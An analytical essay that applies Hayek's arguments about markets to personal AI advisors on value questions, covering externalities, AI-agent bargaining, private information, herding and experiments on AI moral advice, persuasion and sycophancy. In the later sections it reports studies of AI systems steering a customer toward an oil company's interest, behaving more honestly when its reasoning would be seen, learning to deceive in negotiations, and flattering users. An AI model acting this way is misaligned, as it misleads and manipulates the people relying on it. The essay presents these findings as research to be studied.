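Hayek's defence of competition had exceptions. In the third chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that competition works only if owners benefit from all the useful services their property provides and suffer for all the damage it does to others. Competition will not supply signposts because nobody can charge every traveller who reads one. Factory smoke and noise, and some effects of deforestation and farming, reach people who never agreed to accept them in return for payment. Hayek accepted that the authorities have to regulate directly in these cases. He also thought that competition deals poorly with many problems of modern towns, where people live close together. The libertarian economist Walter Block, in *Hayek's Road to Serfdom*, calls Hayek's support for laissez-faire "lukewarm, at best".

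Two of Hayek's other points also apply to values. He argued that the failure of competition in one field is no reason to suppress it in fields where it can work. He also argued that competition needs a legal framework even where it works, including protection against fraud and the exploitation of ignorance, and he thought legislators were far from completing that framework. A Hayekian case for letting people settle value questions for themselves is therefore compatible with many rules. But his examples of damage are mostly physical, while damage from choices about values often falls on customs and relationships that many people maintain together.

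### A hundred good decisions with a bad result

Suppose 100 people in a village have a custom of visiting one another's elderly parents. Each could stop and spend the time on work worth 10 to her by her own standards. Everyone who stops leaves each of the others worse off by 0.2, because their parents get fewer visits.

Whatever the others do, each villager is 10 better off if she drops out. If they all do, each gains 10 and loses 0.2 for every one of the 99 others:

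10 − (99 × 0.2) = −9.8.

Everyone ends up 9.8 worse off than if the custom had continued. None of them was mistaken about her own values, and a loyal personal AI advisor might have told each of them to go ahead.

Unlike the formal models, this result doesn't require adding one person's good to another's, because every villager loses by her own standards. But if only 30 people leave, each of them is 4.2 points better off and each of the 70 who stay is 6 points worse off. Saying that the village as a whole has lost then means adding up points from different scales.

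The villagers already know everything relevant, so more local knowledge would not prevent the loss, but caring about one another would. Someone who leaves imposes a total cost of 19.8, so a villager who gave her neighbours' losses a little more than half the weight of her own would stay. Reflection may well lead people to care in this way, since "what if everyone did that?" is one of the first questions a moral philosopher would ask. But an intent-aligned AI has to raise that question only if its user would want it to.

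The figure of 0.2 also depends on a judgement about what counts as an externality. Suppose a villager leaves the church, and each of her 99 neighbours is slightly upset. If their distress counts as an externality of 0.2 each, it adds up to 19.8 and outweighs her gain of 10. Counted this way, a large enough majority could veto any unusual way of life. Mill would limit experiments of living only where they harmed others, and he did not regard mere disapproval as harm. Villagers who disagree with him about that will also disagree with him about whether there is an externality.

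### Bargaining through AI agents

The economist Ronald Coase offered a way to deal with externalities without a planner. He argued in 1960 that two parties who strike a mutually advantageous agreement reach an efficient solution (Samuelson, 2009, *A comment on the Coase theorem*). In the village, a woman who wanted to drop out would have to pay each neighbour 0.2, or 19.8 in all. Since leaving is worth only 10 to her, she would stay. If it were worth 30, she could compensate everybody and still be 10.2 better off.

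If she had a right to leave, the neighbours might have to pay her to stay instead. They could raise the 10 she would need by giving about 0.1 each, half of what each would lose if she left. She stays under either rule, but under this one she gets paid.

Krier thinks AI agents could handle negotiations too numerous for people, such as those between all 4,950 pairs in a village of 100. In his example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma quotes delivery trucks a high price for entering the street. A truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour, and the price falls to zero for a neighbour in labour on her way to hospital. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, also expects agents to negotiate and check agreements cheaply on people's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity?* likewise predicts a dramatic fall in transaction costs, the costs of finding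 partners, reaching agreements and enforcing them. It adds that the results will depend on how firms design agents and make money from them.

Noise and traffic suit this kind of bargaining better than values do. Some of the people affected cannot bargain. The daughter's father may soon be too ill to instruct an agent, and small children and people not yet born cannot instruct one. Someone else would have to decide what a loss is worth to them, which is itself a value question.

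Bargains also depend on what people start with. Krier accepts that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash, and that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Someone must also decide first whether residents have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier would start with the rights in existing law, leave changes to democratic politics, and give people "agent vouchers" so that the poor are represented too. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog, which published the essay, objected that people with more powerful agents could still outwit everyone else.

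Krier proposes deciding community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by votes of equal weight instead of payments. Yet when a developer in the same essay wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, Krier calls it a simple matter of economics and has the developer's agent find the price at which every homeowner would agree. It is hard to see who would decide which questions go to a vote unless people had already agreed on which values money may override.

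Some friction is also useful. Another reader pointed out that the effort of overcoming it can show how much someone cares, and that employers learn less from tailored job applications now that AI writes them easily. A brother who drives four hours to ask his sister for help shows her how much he cares in a way that a message from his agent would not.

Market failures are also harder to correct when people disagree about the size of the harm. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, argue that taxes on harmful activities require precise knowledge of the harm, while Coase's solution requires frictionless bargaining. They propose payments that depend on how far each person's action departs from the average and on an outcome that everyone can observe. That might work for air pollution, but before using it for a decline in neighbourliness, people would have to agree on how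 to measure that decline.

### Private information

Even if bargaining costs nothing and the siblings are equally well off, they may miss a good deal because neither knows what the other would accept. Say the daughter would pay her brother to take their father at weekends. Let *c* be the least he would accept and *v* the most she would pay, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each sibling knows only their own figure.

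Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied bargaining methods in which each side does best by reporting honestly, nobody who expects to lose has to take part, and no outsider puts in money. They proved that no such method can produce a deal exactly when the buyer's value *v* is greater than the seller's cost *c*, if the ranges of *v* and *c* overlap and every value within each range is possible.

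Requiring honesty excludes fewer methods than it seems to. For any bargaining game, even one that involves deception, someone could build a program that asks both sides for their true figures and then plays the game as they would have played it. The program would produce the same deals, and neither side would have a reason to lie to it. So the theorem also covers haggling, sealed offers and exchanges between very clever AI agents. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026), Figueroa similarly argues that asymmetric information seriously hinders mutually beneficial agreements in negotiations generally.

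The loss is easy to calculate in the siblings' case. Let *x* be the gap between *v* and *c*. A gap of size *x* has probability density 1 − *x*, so if every worthwhile deal took place, the average gain would be

∫₀¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6.

Under the best possible mechanism, the siblings make a deal only if the gap is at least 1/4. Starting the same integral at 1/4 gives an expected gain of 9/64, about 84% of 1/6. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile deals fail, but those are the deals with the least to gain.

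In a simple procedure that does this well, both siblings name a price at the same time, and if hers is higher, they trade at the midpoint. He has a reason to ask for more than his minimum, and she has a reason to offer less than her maximum. If he would accept 0.40 and she would pay 0.60, he asks for about 0.52 and she offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.20. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile deal to happen would have to contribute at least 1/6, as much as the deals are worth on average.

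In *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, Schottmüller (2023) lists several exceptions to the theorem from earlier work. The loss disappears in a market with many buyers and sellers, and it can disappear if both parties own a share of the good from the start. The siblings might therefore do better if custom made each of them responsible for half of their father's care than if it made her responsible for all of it.

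Schottmüller shows that people can gain more from bargaining when they know less about their own limits. Suppose the daughter knew only whether the weekends were worth more than 1/3 to her, and her brother knew only whether he would accept less than 2/3. They could agree on a fixed price of 1/2 whenever both answers were yes. Their average gain would be 4/27, or 89% of the maximum. This is more than they could get if they knew their own figures exactly, because they would have less to hide. With slightly finer information, the gain rises to 97.5% of the maximum. An advisor that helps someone work out precisely what she would accept may therefore make agreement a little harder to reach, at least in this stylised setting.

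Private information also weakens Krier's answer to holdouts, residents who demand an absurd price for their consent. He would have homeowners enter their minimums privately in a bargaining club, which makes the developer a single offer and pays everyone a common price. He says that padding one's figure would only risk killing the deal. But suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 60. If all must consent and all get the same price, that price has to be at least 60. The third owner's figure sets the price, so he has reason to claim 80 if he thinks the developer can afford it. Krier also proposes taxing whatever figure people claim, which discourages exaggeration. But a poor man who truly would not sell his Sunday quiet for ten million dollars could not afford the tax on an honest claim.

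Unlike people, AI agents may be able to open their records to each other. If both siblings could see both figures, Schottmüller notes, there would be no loss. Neither agent would want to go first, but each could commit to disclose if the other did. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which such conditional disclosure sustains efficient outcomes. The records would have to be verifiable, because agents that bargain without such checks may learn to lie. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models with private information bargained by text, and reinforcement learning aimed at getting better deals produced deceptive agents in several training set-ups.

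Verification works well for facts such as a bank balance or a train timetable, but less well for how much the daughter minds losing her weekends. Her agent can prove that it holds a certain figure, but not that the figure is true, since she could have given it a low one before the talks began. An estimate drawn from years of conversation would be harder to fake, but sharing it would expose much more of her. Once she is able to disclose, refusing also looks like an admission, so she may feel she has to reveal more than she wants to. If her brother learns that she would pay almost anything to escape a feeling of guilt, he can use that long after they have settled the weekends. Disclosure could recover much of the missing 16% in disputes about money, but in disputes about values it may do more harm than good. And if the brother thinks it wrong to take money for looking after his own father,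 he has no figure to disclose.

### Why people try too few ways of living

Learning about values also resembles Hayek's signposts. The Cosmos Institute observes that an entrepreneur who tries something new creates knowledge whether he succeeds or fails. If he succeeds, he also earns a profit, at least until others copy him. A family that tries an unfamiliar way of life also teaches its neighbours something, but cannot charge them for it.

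Suppose a family is thinking of sharing a house with two others so that they can look after their parents together. It expects to gain 3 and lose 5. A hundred other families would each gain 0.1 from seeing how things went, so the total gain would be 13 and the total loss 5. But the family itself would be 2 worse off, so it doesn't try. Economists call this kind of experiment a public good, and people left to themselves produce too little of it. The shortage is less severe because some people enjoy being first and others win admiration for it. Lessons from failure are probably the scarcest, because people tend to keep quiet about their failures.

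The families who do experiment may still teach the rest very little, because people copy one another too soon. This is called herding. Suppose one of two ways of caring for parents is better, and each family has a private impression of which it is that is right 60% of the time. The families choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices but not the impressions behind them. If the first two choose alike, the third should follow them even if its own impression points the other way, because two impressions outweigh one. The fourth family is in the same position, and so is every later one, so nobody learns anything more. If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. The probability that the herd settles on the worse option is

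0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.31.

If 101 families had each voted on their own impression, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

Personal AI advisors could make herding worse or better. An advisor that tells the daughter what most people in her position did will speed up herding. One that tells her what people thought before they looked at anyone else, and how they felt about their choice five years later, gives her information she couldn't get from the choices alone. Users would have to consent to sharing their records, and their first impressions would have to be their own, not all the product of one model. A public fund could deal with the shortage of experiments by paying people to report honestly on unusual ways of living. The fund would not have to approve of those ways of living, although somebody would still have to choose which reports to pay for.

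### The market for advisors

Advice on how to live is a credence good, one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual comparison. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair does not know whether it needed the repair. A second mechanic could tell him, but there may be no second expert who could settle whether advice on values was good. The advice can also change the standard by which the client judges it. If an advisor persuades the daughter that she owes her father little, she may be satisfied with the advice whether or not it was good.

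Sellers of credence goods can profit from buyers' difficulty in judging quality. An AI provider that depends on subscriptions has a reason to tell users what they like to hear, and researchers have measured how much models flatter users and how far they can persuade people. An AI advisor may also steer users for someone else's benefit. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI agent may serve alongside its user's.

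In one test on the blog sphelps, described in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, an AI agent given an oil company's values advised a customer who wanted an electric car for environmental reasons. It recommended a petrol-driven Porsche instead and wrote a justification about market dynamics. The agent was more likely to choose the electric car when the customer was going to see its explanation. This single, contrived test suggests that making agents show their reasons may help. It would help less with values, since an advisor steering someone's values would do it through the reasons it gave her.

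Steering matters more if only a few firms supply the advice. Goldfarb expects competition among models to limit their makers' power. Hayek similarly argued that propaganda has a different kind of effect when one authority controls every source of information. Without independent propagandists pulling in other directions, that authority can shape even intelligent people who have long had no other source. Usage records can show how concentrated the use of AI advisors is.

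Krier expects that users will be able to switch agents with almost no effort or expense, and that they will quickly identify and abandon agents that exploit them. Both expectations are doubtful for advice on values. An agent that has advised someone for ten years is hard to replace unless she can take its records with her. And users can abandon a bad advisor only if they can recognise one. Krier himself says that the hardest part of his scheme is designing an agent that is aligned with its user, and showing that it is.

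### Paying advisors by results

Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman propose another remedy in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*. They think markets often go wrong because suppliers sell what is easy to measure, such as hours or subscriptions, when buyers want something hard to measure. They don't think personal AI agents would change this. Google has no reason to manage a billion different $20 contracts, so every agent would face the same take-it-or-leave-it terms that its user faces now.

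They would therefore have an AI intermediary bargain for many users at once and pay suppliers according to how much good they did. It would interview users about what they want and check later whether they got it. It would group people with similar needs and offer each supplier a contract with a minimum and a maximum price, so that a confident car mechanic could accept a wider range than a cautious one. It would also advance money to suppliers waiting for results. If AI advisors were paid this way, the daughter's provider might earn a little if she came to regret its help and several times as much if the help proved good.

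Contracts of this kind exist where results are easy to check. Airlines pay for maintenance by the hours their aircraft can fly, some health insurers pay according to patients' health, and cloud computing firms tie their fees to server uptime. Klingefjord and Edelman think AI could make vaguer outcomes as easy to assess. They planned to test this in the summer of 2025 by matching 200 people with social events and outings. In August, the Meaning Alignment Institute was looking for people to test a social app for the research.

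The Cosmos Institute objects that prices would then depend on "a system's approximation of a person's approximation" of a good life. The user gives a rough account of what she wants, and the system turns it into criteria it can score. Most people would never look at the judgements built into those scores. Klingefjord and Edelman propose that several audited nonprofit intermediaries compete, with their assessment methods open to inspection. The Cosmos Institute doubts that choosing among rival theories of one's own good would be better than choosing among rival products.

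The objection is fairly weak for car repair, because a car either runs for two years or breaks down, but it is strong for advice on values. There the assessor is itself offering a credence good, so someone would have to assess the assessor. A reader added that results often depend on things outside the supplier's control, as when a gym's customer never turns up. But a provider that earns money for as long as the daughter keeps paying is not neutral either, since it already assumes that whatever she keeps paying for is good for her. An intermediary might do better with a cruder test, such as asking her a year later whether she stands by her decision. That would leave less room for hidden judgement, though a lack of regret proves little here, as elsewhere.

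### Common rules and common answers

Some of these failures require a common rule, and others require a common answer to a value question. A common answer decides for everybody what is good or right, while a common rule limits what people may do or provides a way to settle conflicts, and lets them disagree about the reasons. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek argued that the state should set rules for general types of situations, fixed in advance so that people could plan around them, and leave everything that depends on time and place to individuals.

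The village needs only a rule. All 100 people would vote to keep the custom, since each gets 0 if it continues and −9.8 if it collapses. One might vote for it out of religious duty, another out of affection and a third because she expects to be old herself. Hayek thought people are most likely to agree on common action when the shared aim is a means that each can use for different purposes, as it is here.

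The market for advisors also needs mainly rules. A law could make providers reveal who pays them, forbid secret payments for steering users, let users move their records to a competitor, and stop one company from buying the rest. People with opposite views on how to live could support all of it. Flattery is harder to regulate, because a ban would need a standard of good advice, but a regulator could still forbid providers from training models merely to win users' approval. Private information seems to need neither a rule nor an answer to a value question in most cases, because people can live with losing some of the smaller deals.

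When people disagree about who or what counts, society has to settle on a common answer. Before people can bargain over noise, someone must decide whether residents have a right to quiet, which Krier calls a constitutional choice. The same is true of whether offending a neighbour counts as harming them, and whether an animal or an unborn child has interests that others must respect. Krier would also have the state prohibit actions that create catastrophic risks, rather than leave them to the market, because no payment could compensate for an engineered pandemic. Nearly everyone agrees with this, but people disagree about animals and the unborn, so any law on those questions will overrule some of them.

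Legislatures and courts already supply common answers, slowly and in the open, and nothing here shows that a central AI should. Krier, following Acemoglu, concedes that a ruler cannot make a binding promise not to abuse power later, because nobody stands above the ruler to enforce it. The same is true of anyone who sets common answers. These answers can also be narrow. The law can forbid nursing homes to neglect their patients and still leave the daughter to decide about surgery. But it cannot let every family decide whether a neglected father has a claim on anyone, because that would in effect decide that he has none.

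## Experiments on traders with private information and on people advised by AI

The comparison with markets assumes that trade, when nothing goes wrong, combines the scattered knowledge of many people. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories for decades. More recently, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on people advised by AI. These experiments are relevant to the premise that an advisor adds general knowledge and leaves the decision to the person.

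### Traders who know only their own values

The American economist Vernon Smith named a claim he drew from Hayek's work the "Hayek hypothesis". As the economist Brian Albrecht states it, people can realise the gains from trade even though information is scattered among them, nobody directs the market and nobody has to accept a given price. Smith (2010), *Markets as Economizers of Information*, first published in 1982, tested the hypothesis by surveying data from laboratory markets and found strong support.

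In a typical laboratory market, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit of an imaginary good is worth to her and each seller what a unit will cost him. A buyer earns her value minus the price she pays, and a seller earns the price minus his cost. In a double auction, anyone may call out a bid or an offer at any time, and a trade happens when someone accepts.

Suppose four buyers have values of 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. The most they can earn together is 10, which they get if the buyers with values of 10 and 8 trade with the sellers whose costs are 3 and 5. An economist who saw all eight numbers could work out that the price should lie between 6 and 7. Each trader sees only their own number, but groups like this usually come close to the maximum. A market's efficiency is the share of the maximum that its traders earn.

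In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) then replaced the human traders with programs that made random bids and offers but could not buy above their value or sell below their cost. Efficiency rose close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency comes largely from the structure of the double auction, whatever the traders' motives, intelligence or ability to learn.

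Part of the reason is that efficiency can be high even when traders are poorly matched. In the example, the buyer with a value of 10 might trade with the seller whose cost is 7, the buyer with a value of 8 with the seller whose cost is 5, and the buyer with a value of 6 with the seller whose cost is 3. The matches are poor and there is one trade too many, but the total gain is still 9 out of a possible 10. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's result and traces it to a detail of the trading rules that earlier readers had missed. Other critics found that prices in these simulations never really settle.

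The random traders are a problem for anyone who wants to extend Hayek's argument to values. The laboratory markets did well with traders that did not think at all, because a rule blocked every trade that would have made a loss, whereas proponents of AI-assisted reflection hope that people will answer value questions better because an advisor helps them think. No such rule stops someone from making a bad decision about a duty. Smith's human traders also began with their values, which the experimenter gave them on a card. His experiments therefore show how well people can coordinate once they know what they want, but not how well they can work out what they want, which is what AI-assisted reflection is meant to help with.

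### Traders who each know part of the truth

Hayek's manufacturers also lacked knowledge of the world, such as whether a source of tin had disappeared. In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Plott and Sunder (1988) tested whether a market could pool such information. Subjects traded securities whose payout depended on which of several events had happened, and each trader had only part of the information about the event. According to the theory of rational expectations, traders should infer from the trading what the others know, so that the price ends up where it would be if everyone had all the information.

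The theory made the same prediction for all three series of experiments, and the prediction held in two of them. In one, the traders had identical preferences, meaning the security paid each of them the same. In the other, they could trade a full set of securities, one for each possible event. In the remaining series, a single security paid different traders different amounts, and Plott and Sunder report that the traders pooled very little of what they knew.

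An invented example shows why preferences matter so much. A security pays 50 if event X has happened, 200 if Y has, and 500 if Z has, and the three are equally likely. X has happened, but half the traders know only that it was not Y, and the other half know only that it was not Z. A trader who can rule out Z values the security at 125, the average of 50 and 200. One who can rule out Y values it at 275, and one who could rule out X would value it at 350. So anyone who offers to sell at 130 must have ruled out Z. A buyer who has ruled out Y can then conclude that X has happened and the security is worth 50.

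Now suppose the security pays half of the traders the reverse, 500 for X and 50 for Z. For these traders, ruling out X makes the security worth 125. An offer to sell at 130 may come from a trader of the original kind who has ruled out Z, or from one of the new kind who has ruled out X. The buyer who has ruled out Y cannot tell which, so she learns nothing from the offer. A full set of securities would solve her problem. If one of them paid out only when Z had happened, everyone who had ruled out Z would sell it for almost nothing, whatever their preferences, and the other traders would see its price collapse.

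People who learn from how others live are mostly like the buyer who learns nothing. When the daughter sees a colleague leave surgery to nurse his mother, she can't tell whether he found caring for a parent more rewarding than it looks or never liked surgery. Copying works well among people who want the same things, but many value questions arise because people want different things. To get something like the full set of securities, the daughter would need to know separately how he felt about surgery before he left, what the nursing was like, and what surprised him. A personal AI advisor could collect such answers, but they would be less reliable than the prices in the experiments, because traders lose money when they misjudge a security and people lose none when they misremember how happy they were.

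Even the successes with securities may be less solid than they looked. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues ran markets under Plott and Sunder's conditions and failed to replicate their result. They did find that markets pooled information reliably under another set of conditions, which combined features of the original designs. They concluded that such pooling is "fragile" and that economists should expect it only in limited circumstances. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) cite several experiments in which prices did reveal the truth, but also say that how well this works can vary. Laboratory experiments therefore support Hayek well on trade among people who know their own wants, less well on pooling scattered facts, and hardly at all where the facts are scattered and people's wants differ.

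### Moral advice from a chatbot

The argument's fourth premise assumes that people weigh an AI's advice for themselves and don't simply adopt it.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether this is so. They asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge in order to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, the participants read a piece of advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. Half of the versions named ChatGPT as the source and half named only "a moral advisor", though ChatGPT had written all of them. The percentages who thought it right to push the stranger were:

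| Source named | Argument included | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | no | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference. An earlier experiment by Krügel's team, published in 2023, included arguments in every version and produced similar figures. Krügel and colleagues suspect that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. The design is dated, since the answers came from ChatGPT in December 2022, and the team notes that later versions refuse to take sides on the trolley problem. People also rarely have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and those without settled views on it may be easy to sway.

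*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 for it online. In the first of three studies, 189 British participants read selfish or altruistic advice written by GPT-4o and answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish to the altruistic option. Selfish advice moved their answers about 13 points towards selfishness. It made no difference whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to an invented philosopher with a doctorate, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

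The second study, with 490 people, gave participants grounds to distrust the advisor. They first asked their own questions to an AI that the researchers had instructed to give either good or useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who didn't do their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version much lower, but when it later advised them on the laptop or a similar dilemma, they shifted their opinions just as much as those who had talked to the good version. In the third study, good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation without reasons did, though obviously absurd reasons may have persuaded them less.

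Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and accept it if it seems good enough. This is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, because a person who checks only that a recommendation isn't absurd has mostly handed over the decision. Other evidence supports this concern. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisors more than AI but still tended to move towards the AI's advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people answered moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against common moral norms. An AI that explained its answers influenced them about as much as a human majority did.

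In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong, most of them young, to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The participants then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that had instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later, while high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed the same.

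This study is weaker than its title suggests. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something twice. The ratings in the neutral condition averaged about 5.4, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues say additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but a chatbot that pushed some people away from the middle would have been a better test.

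### AI with instructions to persuade

In the largest of these experiments, the AI's explicit task was to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three of their four studies, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a recent AI model or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

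The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
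| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their own conversations, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words at human speed, instead of nearly 300 words in under a second, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well for both humans and AI.

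Accuracy mattered much less than quantity. How strongly participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. This should worry anyone who values advisors for the general knowledge they add, since the people being advised may be unable to tell good information from bad.

In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

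The effects had mostly faded by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two studies and about five months after the others. Among those who answered, AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Most people drifted back towards their earlier views, which suggests that a single conversation does little lasting harm to people's judgement.

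These figures show roughly how much influence a company or government could gain by changing an advisor's instructions. They do not show how an intent-aligned advisor would affect its user, because it would not be trying to persuade her of anything. It could still sway her by accident, though, if it answered each question with several hundred words of claims that all supported the same view.

### Flattery and other people

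An advisor might also confirm whatever its user already thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models do this and what effect it has. On average, the 11 models they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

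Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that they were in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a critical AI for eight turns. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point higher (25%) on being in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and half a point lower (10%) on willingness to make repairs. The differences were larger for the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those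 who had read a flattering one.

Participants rated the flattering AI's answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again, which gives its provider a commercial reason to keep it flattering. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but did not change its effect on their judgement.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. In the third experiment nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so the critical AI may have made some people more apologetic when they had nothing to apologise for. The forum's verdicts are also value judgements, mostly American ones.

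The flattering replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than the critical ones did, which is the most important finding for value questions. If the daughter's advisor flatters her, she may therefore think less about her brother. Such flattery can make externalities worse even if it never changes her values.

### Personal knowledge and personalised advice

In most of these experiments, participants had no special knowledge of the case, which might involve someone else's uncle and his laptop or a hypothetical stranger on a bridge. By leaving out what people know about their own lives, such experiments may exaggerate how readily people follow an AI.

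Cheng and colleagues' results fit that suspicion. Flattery changed people's belief that they were in the right by 2.0 and 1.5 points in two experiments with imagined quarrels, but by only 1.0 when the quarrel was their own. People who were there can check what the advisor tells them against their own memory of events. The comparison between experiments is only suggestive, since they differed in other ways and people already tend to think they are right about their own quarrels. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar for politics, where AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0).

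Personalisation could help an AI persuade people. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 outdid human debaters on political topics when it had personal information about the people it was talking to. But knowing the user does not seem necessary. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the same information-heavy strategy for every participant in the policy studies, and the models still won. These studies measured persuasion, and an advisor could become better at persuading the daughter without helping her reach decisions she would still endorse years later. None of the experiments measured whether AI advice helps people reach such decisions, which is the main benefit proponents of personal advisors expect.

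These experiments have not fairly tested Koralus's philosophy tutor either, which asks questions and leaves the answers to the user. The nearest evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' human persuaders, who said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. Those conversations changed people's views no more than the fact-heavy ones did. But the persuaders asked questions to change their partners' minds, whereas a tutor would be content if the student kept her view for better reasons. Measuring how far people's views moved would therefore miss most of the difference between a tutor and an advisor that makes recommendations. To compare the two, researchers would have to assign people at random to one or the other, then see which group could explain its decisions better and which still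 agreed with its decisions a year later.

### A million people with the same advisor

A formula from statistics shows how much information a crowd loses when its members' judgements are correlated. Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance (a measure of its likely error) equal to one person's variance divided by *n*. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The crowd therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent people, namely

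*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For a million people and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000,000 / 100,000.9, or almost exactly ten. The table gives the number of independent people that a crowd is worth:

| Size of crowd | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 5.0 |

A crowd is worth at most 1/ρ independent people, where ρ is the correlation between its members' judgments, so beyond a certain point extra people add almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.1, the 101 families who voted on how to care for their parents would be worth about nine independent families, and the majority would be wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 2% if all 101 were independent.

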